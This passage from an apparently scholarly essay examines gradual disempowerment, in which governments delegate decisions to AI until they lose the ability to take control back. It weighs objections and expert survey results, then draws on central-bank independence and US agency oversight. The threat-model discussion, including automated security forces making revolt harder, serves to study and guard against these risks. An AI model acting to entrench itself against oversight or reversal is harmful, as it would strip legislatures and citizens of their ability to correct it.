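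In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions and reserving some attention for important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. These dates come from a numerical model and deserve little weight, because small changes in such a model can reverse the result, and nobody knows to within a percentage point how fast a real ministry loses or rebuilds capacity. Suppose an institution loses 10% of its remaining capacity each year, rebuilds 6% of whatever is missing, and can't recover once it falls below 40% of its original capacity. It crosses that line in year 19. If it rebuilds 7% instead, it levels off at about 41% and never crosses.

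The cycle is more useful than the dates because a researcher could look for each link in it. Sahoo's remedies, which also follow from the cycle, include budgets for prevention that only a supermajority can change, and a rule that people must deliberate on some high-impact decisions even where AI would decide better, because the skill fades without use. The rule would make some decisions worse today to preserve a skill the institution may need later. A legislature might reasonably accept that for a few important powers, but not for routine ones such as issuing parking permits.

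### Whether people would push back

Jedlička's main objection to these scenarios is that almost nobody in them resists. Each loss of influence causes the next, with no feedback in the other direction. People have resisted technological change before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

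On this view, fear of AI can redirect its development before the most capable systems exist. Jedlička calls the point at which such reactions become strong enough to do this a "social singularity". A forecast of disempowerment might then turn out wrong because it frightened people into preventing the outcome. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union has stricter AI law and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Communist Party tightly controls deployment in China. Several different outcomes therefore look more likely than the single "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

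This is a good objection to any scenario in which control declines smoothly, but conflict doesn't necessarily reverse the decline. The loom-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before anything interrupted it. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolt harder, which is one reason the loss of control might be permanent.

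The objection that people will resist is strongest for the next several years, when resistance could still hurt employers and governments, and weakest for the end of the scenario. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed writers. A strike doesn't threaten employers if AI already does the strikers' work, and a government that doesn't depend on protesters' taxes or on the loyalty of human police has less reason to worry about a protest. If people push back only after they have lost most of their leverage, the objection will have been right that they resist, but they will probably be too late to regain control.

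The argument that countries must delegate to keep up with one another is much more convincing for defence, and perhaps for economic policy, than for the welfare decisions that make up so much of what governments delegate. An army that decides more slowly than its enemy may lose a war, but keeping human staff in a pension office carries no comparable risk. For most civilian administration, the pressure to delegate comes from budgets and impatient voters, and a legislature can resist that pressure if it cares enough.

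### Whether slow adoption would keep people in control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that AI will spread through important institutions as fast as its abilities improve. A model can improve in months, but a hospital or a ministry has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. Institutions are most cautious where mistakes are most dangerous, so society would have time to learn from early failures.

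They also argue that people don't need to be cleverer than an AI system to control it. An organisation can limit what the system has access to, monitor it, audit it, and build in fail-safes that stop it when something looks wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and they expect firms that deploy badly controlled systems to suffer for it.

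Slow adoption is a strong objection to predictions of a sudden takeover, but a weaker one to gradual disempowerment, which does not depend on speed. A transfer of power over forty years could be harder to resist than one over four, since each cohort of officials would inherit an arrangement that already looked normal. Slow adoption does allow time for repair, and in the toy calculation above, one extra percentage point of repair each year was enough to prevent the loss.

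The reply about control is harder to dismiss. If supervision becomes the main human job, people keep real authority and the third step fails. But market pressure is stronger on companies than on ministries. A taxi firm whose cars crash loses passengers, whereas a benefits claimant can't take their claim to another department. Supervision also costs money, so an institution under pressure to save will eventually consider automating it too.

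### Whether well-aligned AI would warn people

A more hopeful objection starts from the assumption that technical researchers succeed and AI systems honestly try to do what their users want. A minister could then ask whether the department was losing control of its decisions, and get a truthful, well-informed answer and a plan for fixing the problem. Citizens could ask too, and people would lose control by accident only if they repeatedly ignored very good advice. A tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer or an economist would have the equivalent of both, so rich lobbies' current advantage might shrink. In terms of the formal models, AI would make checking easier as well as making the agent better, and the head of the benefits office might check more than she did before.

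Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system might do exactly what its user asks while society as a whole moves somewhere none of the users wanted. A company's AI system helps it lobby, a ministry's helps it cut staff, and a warning doesn't remove anybody's reason to carry on. Governments have had good warnings about climate change for decades, and global emissions kept rising for most of that time. But warnings do sometimes work. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out certain industrial gases after scientists warned that they were destroying the ozone layer. Substitutes were available and few industries had to change. Replacing AI in an administration that had come to depend on it would probably be more like giving up fossil fuels.

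The effect of an AI adviser also depends on whom it serves. A system that faithfully serves a minister may help that minister avoid awkward questions from parliament. Honest AI would protect public control best if parliaments, courts, auditors and ordinary citizens had systems as good as the government's, with access to the same records. So alignment makes the scenario less likely but doesn't rule it out, and much of the remaining risk depends on who has the help of these systems.

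### What experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, first assuming no new safeguards and then assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

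One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. Of the experts, 127 claimed expertise in it, but it was not among the five most severe risks. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its average lies between 5% and 10%. One expert put the chance at 10% without new safeguards and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment as one reason. Another thought the risk would be badly neglected over the next five years, even though most of the chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come in that period.

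These numbers are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment than they seem. The category mixes institutional delegation with personal dependence, and one expert's comment on it concerns people who use chatbots as therapists. Five years is also short for a process that might take decades, so a low figure would not refute the scenario. The figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also cite *Gradual Disempowerment* in explaining their results, so the survey partly measures how far the argument has spread.

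The survey did not ask the experts which remedies would work, but Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest some in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their public summary of the study. They write that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for problems caused by competition or the replacement of human labour, which may also need competition policy and labour protections. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that aligning each system separately would leave part of the problem unaddressed.

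### Drift or decision

All these scenarios assume that people lose control without meaning to. They could also give it up on purpose, if they came to believe that a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, would govern better than they do. A government that wanted to rule this out might let AI systems complete tasks, such as driving a car, but not govern society. Public institutions would find this distinction hard to apply because governing consists largely of tasks. Deciding one request for a benefit advance is a task, but deciding more than a million a year, by a rule that nobody wrote down, comes close to making policy. A government could therefore hand over policymaking through contracts that each delegate only a task, without any official deciding to do so.

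A deliberate handover would at least be visible. Parliament could debate it, attach conditions and set a date for review, and the public would know what it had agreed to. It would destroy control only if people could no longer take the power back, and the same test applies to gradual drift.

### What a scenario can establish

A scenario can show that an outcome doesn't require something people had thought essential. Kulveit and colleagues do this well, giving good reason to think that people could lose control without a hostile machine, a coup or a single foolish decision. A government therefore can't reassure itself just because its systems work and its ministers mean well.

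A scenario argument cannot establish how likely permanent loss of control is. If each of six steps had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six happening would be 53%. At 70% each, it would be only 12%. This calculation is too simple, because the steps are connected. For example, the budget pressure that leads a ministry to adopt AI may also lead it to dismiss the people who could check the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that every step needs its own evidence and that support for one doesn't carry over to the next. There is quite good evidence that governments are delegating more to software, some evidence that states behave better when they depend on their citizens, and very little evidence about whether a loss of control would be permanent.

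Some versions are also hard to test. Sahoo writes that the decline would be invisible because it would be gradual, and that people would defend each step as reasonable. That may be true, but well-run delegation would look the same from outside, so calm and efficient institutions aren't evidence for the theory. Kulveit and colleagues propose better tests for the economy, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. Equivalent tests for a government department might be how often officials reverse the software's decisions, how long staff could keep the service going without it, and whether they have ever tried to do so.

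The last of these can be studied now, because long before AI, governments were giving power to bodies they only partly understood. Legislatures have sometimes taken power back from their agencies. If they could regain it after decades of dependence on expert staff, the sixth step is less plausible, at least when power is delegated to humans.

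## The historical record: central banks

Until May 1997, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set the country's interest rates. A committee at the Bank of England has set them since then, and no government has taken the power back. Central banks are a natural place to look for the slow loss of control that the scenarios describe, because they have spent decades making decisions that few legislators could make themselves. They are also unusual, because governments gave up this power deliberately and wanted it to be hard to take back.

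### Why governments gave up interest rates

Lower interest rates make borrowing cheaper, so people spend more and firms hire, but prices rise later. A government facing an election is tempted to take the early benefit and leave the inflation for afterwards. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) identified a deeper problem, which affects even a government that cares only about the public's welfare. Promising low inflation is the best policy today, but once people have set wages and prices expecting low inflation, breaking the promise becomes the best policy. People expect this, so they don't believe the promise.

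*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) made this precise. In a simplified version, output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Let x be inflation, in points above the target, and let z be the x people expected. Output is then x − z points above normal. The policymaker wants it to be k points above normal and gives output a weight of w, so she picks the x that minimizes x² + w(x − z − k)².

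Take w = 0.5 and k = 4, and suppose people trust the target, so z is zero. Her best choice is to let inflation run 1.33 points above target, which raises output by 1.33 points. People then expect 1.33 next time, which raises her best choice to 1.78. Expectations and inflation keep rising until they meet at w × k, or 2 points above target. Because people now expect that inflation, output is back to normal, but inflation is still 2 points above target. Her score on her own formula, where lower is better, is 12. It would have been 8 if she could have bound herself to the target.

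In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Rogoff proposed handing the decision to a banker with a lower w. At w = 0.1, the excess inflation is only 0.4 points, but the banker does less to protect output from shocks. If an oil shock would push output 3 points below normal, a policymaker with w = 0.5 lets inflation rise by an extra point and holds the fall in output to 2 points. The banker lets inflation rise by about a quarter of a point, and output falls by 2.7. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who dislikes inflation more than society does but still cares about output.

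In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal loses when the agent's preferences differ from hers, but with a central banker she gains from the difference, provided she can't overrule the banker whenever she feels tempted. A benefits department that automates its work to save money has no such reason to limit its own discretion, so the success of central banks doesn't justify making its software hard to overrule.

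The success of independent central banks is also less clear than it looks. Alesina and Summers, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared 16 developed countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment were unrelated to independence, so countries seemed able to keep inflation low without slower growth or higher unemployment.

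Posen (1993) replied, in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tend to have both low inflation and an independent bank. *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) examined more countries, controlled for other factors such as openness to trade, and found that independence explained little. But in Turkey, the president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Independence probably does help to lower inflation, especially where politicians would otherwise set very bad policy, but the early correlations overstated its effect.

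British figures have the same weakness. Inflation has averaged 2.5% since independence, compared with 7.3% in the thirty years before, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). But the government had adopted an inflation target in 1992, when the Chancellor still set interest rates, and inflation had already settled at around 2.5% by 1997. Cheap imports then helped hold prices down across the rich world. In evidence to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), the journalist Martin Wolf called the contribution of independence difficult to assess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

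### Splitting the target from the instrument

A few days after the 1997 election, Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor, announced that the Bank of England would control its interest rate, called Bank Rate, while the government would still set the inflation target. The target was 2.5% at first and has been 2%, on a different price index, since 2003. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets Bank Rate by majority vote. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining how long the MPC expects to take to bring it back.

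When inflation is far enough from the target, the Bank must write a letter whether or not anyone complains. The Office for National Statistics calculates the inflation rate, so the Bank can't avoid writing by changing how it measures its own success. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that a letter would be required perhaps 40% to 60% of the time. Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026) reports that the Bank went ten years before it had to write one. Letters became routine after inflation rose to 11.1% in October 2022, a 41-year high. The Bank of England's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) dates from this September.

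The letter requires only an explanation. The law doesn't let a chancellor dismiss members of the MPC for missing the target, so the consequences that Bovens considers essential to accountability are weak. Elected politicians can still change the mandate, and Parliament could end the arrangement with an ordinary Act. Anyone can see the inflation rate every month, and the Treasury employs many economists who understand interest rates. Britain can therefore still notice and understand problems with this delegation, correct them, and withdraw it if necessary, even though ministers have no say in individual decisions. The euro area has less of this ability because the European Central Bank (ECB) gets its mandate from a treaty that the member states can change only together, so no national parliament can withdraw it.

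### A bigger job under the same target

The trouble started in 2009, when interest rates were close to zero and the Bank adopted a new instrument, quantitative easing (QE). It created money to buy financial assets, mostly government bonds, in order to push down longer-term interest rates. Its balance sheet grew from about 5% of GDP to about 50% by late 2021. The inflation target was still 2%, and chancellors approved each increase in the ceiling on purchases, but the Bank's actions now had much larger effects on the public finances. The Treasury had promised to cover any losses, and when interest rates rose it had to pay out tens of billions of pounds.

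The contract containing that promise, the Deed of Indemnity, is secret, so taxpayers had taken on a very large risk under terms that their representatives were not allowed to read. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the Lords that he had seen nothing in it that would "excite people" if the Treasury published it. The Treasury refused to publish it, citing market-sensitive information. Lord Bridges, who chaired the inquiry, pointed out in a debate that these accounts are hard to reconcile (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

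Parliament and ministers meanwhile gave the Bank new jobs. After the 2008 financial crisis, it became responsible for winding up failing banks, monitoring risks to the whole financial system, and supervising individual banks and insurers. Its staff grew from 1,904 in 2010 to 5,239 in 2023, largely because of these responsibilities. It had one deputy governor before the 1998 Act and has had four since 2016. Successive chancellors also used their annual remit letters to add matters that the Bank's committees must consider, such as climate change. The chair of the Bank's board, the Court of Directors, counted about 31 such matters for the committee that supervises banks.

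Elected politicians caused most of this growth. Sir Howard Davies, a former deputy governor, suspected that they wanted to pass the Bank some questions that were too difficult politically. That fits Epstein and O'Halloran's argument that legislators delegate what they handle worst. In the usual picture of mission creep, by contrast, an ambitious agency takes power unnoticed.

It is harder to tell whether the extra duties did any harm. Several witnesses thought they distracted the Bank from inflation. But Donald Kohn, who spent ten years on its Financial Policy Committee, never felt that a secondary objective had diverted that committee from its main one, and the economist Ricardo Reis saw no "smoking gun" evidence that monetary policy had shifted. The extra duties may have done more damage to scrutiny of the Bank, because judging whether a central bank has given the right amount of thought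 to thirty-one different things is much harder than checking whether inflation is near 2%.

### Scrutiny falls behind

The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee concluded that the Bank should stay independent, but that scrutiny had not kept pace with its powers and a "democratic deficit" had emerged. Paul Tucker, another former deputy governor, told the inquiry that major changes to the Bank's regime had been made with hardly any public discussion. In 2016 Parliament abolished an internal oversight committee made up only of the Court's non-executive directors. The Bank has an Independent Evaluation Office, set up under a 2014 plan, but it is part of the Bank and draws its staff from there. Davies could not recall seeing anything the office had produced.

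The Lords also criticised the Bank's handling of inflation after the pandemic. Like most central banks, it had called the rise temporary, and Bridges complained that the MPC was unanimous about this month after month. The Bank's forecasting models nearly always predicted that inflation would return to 2%, which made them poor tools for noticing when policy was failing. A benefits office would have the same problem with a model that nearly always forecast success.

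The committee wanted the Treasury to shorten the remit letters, publish them in draft and release the Deed of Indemnity. It asked for an independent review of appointments, since three of the four deputy governors had worked at the Treasury. It also wanted Parliament to review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

Bailey's letter of reply, *Economic Affairs Committee report* (2024), welcomed the support for independence and defended most of what the Lords had criticised. He wrote that four deputies allowed the Bank to cover all its policy areas and that MPC discussions were "open, frank and forensic". He left many of the recommendations to the government or Parliament, as he largely had to. In Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), the government said it would not publish draft letters or the Deed and had no plans to review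 appointments. It had shortened the Financial Policy Committee's remit letter by 20%, and it left Parliament to decide on the five-yearly review. Bridges called the replies "somewhat defensive".

Reform since then has mostly concerned forecasting. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting methods and made twelve recommendations in 2024. The Bank accepted them all and published its first Forecast Evaluation Report in January 2026, which should help outsiders notice errors. But Bernanke's terms of reference excluded past decisions, so he could not examine what had gone wrong in 2021.

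MPs on the Treasury Committee opened a wider inquiry in September 2026, asking among other things whether the Bank has exceeded its remit and whether the ways of holding it to account are adequate. In its evidence, as Financial News summarises it, the Bank defends the core of the framework and notes that many other countries review their central bank's remit only about every five years. This is true, but a yearly letter that hardly anyone debates may give Parliament less control than a thorough review every five years. The Bank also accepts that ministers and Parliament ultimately decide the framework, so Parliament can still strengthen its scrutiny, which has fallen behind.

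### Powers that nobody has used

When the government nationalised the Bank of England in 1946, it took a general power to give the Bank directions, which no government has ever used. For monetary policy, the 1998 Act replaced that power with a narrower one, which lets the Treasury direct the Bank only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the order within 28 days, and it lapses after three months. The Treasury has never used this power either.

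Australian law lets the government impose its own policy if it cannot agree with the Reserve Bank of Australia, but the government must then put its reasons and the bank's statement before Parliament. No government has used this power. In 2023 an official review, *An RBA fit for the future*, recommended abolishing it, arguing that it weakened the bank's independence. The treasurer agreed and introduced a bill to repeal it. Former treasurers and former governors of the bank objected that elected politicians should be able to overrule the bank in an emergency, and Parliament kept the power when it reformed the bank in 2024.

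As with an agency that Congress never punishes, the record alone can't show whether an unused power restrains anyone, but the wording of the law gives some clues. The British power is meant for extreme circumstances, so a governor choosing between 4% and 4.25% has no reason to think about it. The Australian power could in principle apply to that decision, but a treasurer who used it would have to publish the bank's objections, and investors would probably demand higher interest on government debt. Few treasurers would accept that to change the rate by a quarter of a point. These powers most likely have little effect from month to month, and matter mainly because they settle in advance who decides in a crisis.

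Ministers may also influence central banks informally. Tax Research UK's *Is the Bank of England really independent* (2025) argues that the Bank's independence is a sham and that the Chancellor steers it through "soft power", citing its behaviour after 2008 and during the pandemic. The Treasury runs most appointments to the MPC, and a non-voting Treasury official attends its meetings. But central banks in other countries also cut rates and bought bonds in those years, so the Bank's actions are at least as consistent with economists reaching similar conclusions as with pressure from the Chancellor.

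An unused override is less useful when the agent is software, because the threat of it doesn't deter a model. The override has to work when someone uses it. If a minister overruled the Bank, its staff would carry out the new policy, but an automated benefits office may no longer have the staff to do the same. A department that wants to keep this power could practise using it, perhaps by processing a day's claims without the software every few months and timing the work.

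### Whether democracies may delegate at all

Some critics think elected governments must always be able to reverse experts' decisions. The economist Paul Samuelson told the US Congress in 1964 that American life had no place for a central bank answerable only to its own discretion. In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, van 't Klooster reads Samuelson as holding this view and rejects it. There are too few elected officials to take every political decision, and many of them lack the time or expertise. Van 't Klooster's decisive objection is that forbidding governments to give experts the final say would itself restrict democracy, because voters may want a government that delegates.

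On this view, the elected government should control economic policy unless it can justify delegating part of it. It has to show that delegation improves monetary policy enough to make up for the loss of what van 't Klooster calls economic sovereignty, the government's power to achieve its own economic aims. Before 2008, delegation was fairly easy to justify. Most economists agreed that monetary policy should aim at stable prices. Interest rates also can't be used to favour one firm or group over another, so a government gave up little by handing over control of them.

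Central bankers still had political choices to make. After the Brexit vote in 2016, the Bank of England let inflation rise above its target because it thought preventing this would add 250,000 to unemployment. Critics on the left have long argued that independent central banks favour the financial industry, which wants low inflation, over workers, who want jobs. A reasonable reply is that high inflation also hurts people on low incomes, but how to weigh that against unemployment is a political question on which economists have no special authority.

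The case for delegation has weakened since 2008. By the end of 2018 the ECB had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds under its QE programme. The companies whose debt it bought included oil and gas firms, carmakers and a low-cost airline. Deciding which companies get cheaper credit is a different job from controlling inflation, and van ’t Klooster doubts that central bankers have any special competence for it. A justification for delegating one task covers only that task. For example, a parliament that accepted an AI model for choosing which files to check has not thereby accepted it for refusing claims.

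### Tucker's conditions, and which of them suit software

Tucker, who helped run the Bank of England for years, argues in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (2020) that elected ministers should not control the creation of money, because they could use it as a tax that the legislature never approved. An independent central bank protects the legislature from this, as long as the legislature writes the bank's mandate and can rewrite or cancel it.

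Outsiders must be able to monitor the objective. They can check whether officials "keep inflation at 2%", while "maintain price stability and full employment over the medium to long term" leaves officials free to decide what counts as success. Software needs a monitorable objective at least as much as officials do, and a department can set one, for example a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. Neither the department nor its supplier should be the only source of the measured rate. Inflation is a good test of the Bank partly because another body measures it, and partly because the Bank can't easily change the statistic without changing prices. A recorded error rate is easier to manipulate, like the crime figures in Christiano's scenario.

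Legislators must also understand the regime well enough to explain it to voters. For this reason, Tucker argues against writing a formula for interest rates into law. Most formulas depend on the "equilibrium real interest rate", which few politicians could explain, but they can explain why low inflation is good. Similarly, a member of parliament doesn't need to know how a machine-learning model weighs its inputs, but should be able to say what it is for, how often it is wrong, and who can switch it off. That would be enough for the legislature to judge the regime, though not for a claimant who wants to know why the system refused her claim.

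Tucker's third condition concerns motive. Economists who recommended binding rules had assumed that somebody would stick to them. Drawing on work by Alesina and Tabellini, Tucker argues that central bankers will do so if they value the esteem of the public and their profession more than popularity, their next job or their own view of the public good. This works only if society can give them that esteem and legislators ask good enough questions to expose failure.

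The events of 2021 suggest that esteem restrains experts only when the people whose esteem matters to them might have judged differently. In a regular survey early in the century, the share of people satisfied with how the Bank controlled inflation exceeded the share dissatisfied by more than 50 percentage points. By August 2023, the dissatisfied were 21 points ahead. The public withdrew its esteem, but only after the damage was done. Other central bankers, whose opinion might have counted for more at the time, had mostly made the same mistake, so they had little reason to think worse of the Bank for it.

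Esteem cannot motivate software, but in one respect it doesn't need to, because a program faces no elections and will apply a fixed rule until someone changes the code. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate, and a computer could follow that rule exactly. But the temptation Kydland and Prescott described would then pass to whoever can edit the program. A government that wanted to bind itself this way would need strict rules about changing the code, and could lose much of its ability to respond to an oil shock or a banking crisis.

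A department can still apply the third condition to the people around the software. Members of the MPC vote under their own names and answer questions from MPs, so each has a public record to protect. A department could likewise name the official responsible for a model, publish the model's results each year, and have that official defend them before a parliamentary committee. This would be unfair, and probably useless, unless the official had the staff, information and real authority to change the model or switch it off.

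## The historical record: legislatures, courts and regulatory agencies

A central bank meets Tucker's call for a monitorable objective because outsiders can judge it by one number, inflation. Most regulators have no such number. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, has to decide which business practices are "unfair or deceptive". Few members of Congress, and few of the judges who hear challenges to the FTC's decisions, could say how many of its decisions last year were right. Congress and the courts have nevertheless supervised agencies like the FTC since the 1880s, mostly without trying to match their expertise.

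### How to supervise people who know more than you

The history of the car airbag shows most of the tools in use. In 1966 Congress told the federal government to set car safety standards that were practicable and met "the need for motor vehicle safety". Under a 1928 Supreme Court decision, a law that delegates power must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. The 1966 law easily met this test, as nearly all such laws do. The Court struck down two laws on this ground in 1935 and has struck down none since. In practice, an agency only has to connect its rules with a purpose in the statute, which can be very broad.

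Notice and comment, the Administrative Procedure Act's process for making new rules, takes more work. The Department of Transportation had to answer every significant comment when it issued a final rule, and it issued about sixty notices on this one standard. Its 1977 rule required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, to protect people who hadn't buckled up. The department expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

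In 1981, under a new president, the department withdrew the rule. Carmakers were planning to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could detach most of these belts, so the department was no longer sure that the rule would save many lives. Insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the department, which had never explained why it didn't simply require airbags, the obvious alternative. The justices could see this omission without knowing any crash physics. In what lawyers call "hard look" review, judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and the main alternatives, and whether its reasons connect the evidence to the decision. They consider only the reasons that the agency gave at the time, not any that its lawyers thought of later.

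Congress had also kept a check. In 1974, after the public revolted against devices that kept a car from starting until the driver buckled up, Congress banned them and gave its two chambers a veto over future rules on automatic restraints. Both chambers let the 1977 rule stand. The day before the *State Farm* decision, the Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't reverse an executive decision without sending a bill to the president.

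The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is a weaker substitute. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can cancel a rule by simple majorities, without a Senate filibuster. The agency may not then issue substantially the same rule. But the president has to sign the cancellation, and presidents rarely want to cancel rules that their own appointees wrote, so the Act works mainly just after the White House changes party. Congress cancelled one rule in the Act's first twenty years and sixteen across 2017 and 2018.

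Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims extraordinary power must show that Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from making power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources under a general phrase in an old law. Nobody can say exactly which questions are major. Gradual delegation could easily escape the test, because no single step has to look extraordinary.

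### Why procedure controls policy

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators impose administrative procedures to keep control of policy, and not only to make agencies fair. Suppose policy is a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The House wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7, and they agree on a law that sets it at 5. The agency prefers 7 and moves policy there. Both chambers would like to return to 5, but the president vetoes the bill. The agency can choose any point between 3 and 7, because the House will block any increase and the president will block any decrease. Legislators therefore cannot rely on punishing the agency afterwards and have to influence it before it acts.

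Notice requirements give legislators early warning, but rules about evidence and the burden of proof may matter even more, because legislators can use them to favour the groups they want the law to serve. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast call this "stacking the deck". A law that makes a chemical company prove its product safe will produce different policy from one that makes the regulator prove it dangerous, even if the regulator employs the same scientists. If the favoured groups later want something else, they will tell the agency, and policy can change to suit them without a new law.

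This should work for software too. A benefits office that stops payments until flagged claimants prove their innocence will harm more honest people than one that must prove fraud first, even if both use the same model. Legislators can decide who has the burden of proof without understanding the model.

But procedure depends on people who can read a notice and afford to respond. The insurers in *State Farm* had a financial interest in fewer injuries, and they had statisticians and lawyers, which most people who lose a benefit do not. Procedure is also slow. In 1983, fourteen years after the department first proposed requiring automatic protection, no such requirement was in force. An office that updates its software every month could not run a full comment process for each version, but it could run one for the software's objective, its error limits and the burden of proof.

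### Judges take back the reading of statutes

From 1984, a precedent called *Chevron* required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if they preferred another. Herring fishermen challenged the precedent after a federal agency read a fisheries law as allowing it to charge them for the observers it placed on their boats, although the law didn't say who should pay in their fishery. In their case, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Agencies still get considerable deference on facts and policy, and Congress can still expressly give them discretion.

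In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended forty years of judicial deference to agencies in one day, without needing any agency's cooperation. The decision gave power to judges, who usually know less about the subject than the agency does. The day before, the Court had suspended an EPA plan to reduce air pollution in an opinion that referred five times to nitrous oxide when it meant nitrogen oxides. The Court corrected the error without changing its reasoning. The case was about whether EPA had explained how its plan would work if some states dropped out, and lower courts had by then suspended it in 12 of its 23 states. A judge who gets the chemistry wrong can still ask a good question about an agency's reasons, but it is more worrying if that judge has the final say on what a technical term in a pollution law means.

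### The president takes back the commissions

A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress used the same model widely. Congressional Digest's *Presidential Firing Power* (2026) counts 32 agencies similar to the first such commission, created in 1887. In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats without giving any of the permitted reasons. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled what was left of the precedent.

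Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion rests on accountability to voters, who can dismiss a president but not a commissioner. If the president can't dismiss the commissioner either, voters have nobody to hold responsible for an agency that enforces some 80 statutes. Under the Constitution's design, Roberts writes, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also doubts that independent agencies were ever free of politics, since an agency that the president can't control often becomes more obedient to Congress.

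Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, accepts that accountability matters but says the Constitution also values continuity and impartiality. Officials who can be fired for any reason have a motive to please the president when they decide a case. The president already had other ways to influence the FTC, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and the agency's priorities changed from one administration to the next. Sotomayor also calls the ruling a "bait and switch" on Congress, which gave these agencies their powers after the Court had said it could make them independent.

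The president clearly gained control of these agencies, as Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, says in a separate opinion. Congress gave them power to write binding rules and to judge disputes under those rules, and the president can now direct how they use that power. A company that the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution under the rules of a third as well.

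Gorsuch also describes a "ratchet effect". Congress delegated these powers by simple majorities, but a president who wants to keep them will veto any bill to take them back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers. In the example with the line, the president can now choose the agency's position and also block its correction. Courts can sometimes overcome this obstacle, because a president cannot veto a judgment. The Standard's *US Supreme Court rejects Trumps unprecedented bid to fire Feds Cook* notes that the justices struck down most of Trump's global tariffs on 20 February 2026.

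Congress lost a way of delegating that it had used for generations. It still controls spending and can write narrower laws. In *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, Torti (2026) urges it to assert its full authority over the bureaucracy now.

It is less clear whether the public gained. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Republicans expected the ruling to make government more accountable to voters, while Democrats feared political interference in areas such as product safety and nuclear energy. Roberts is right that voters now know better whom to blame. But each voter has only one vote for president to cover the FTC, nuclear safety and everything else, and a second-term president can't run again.

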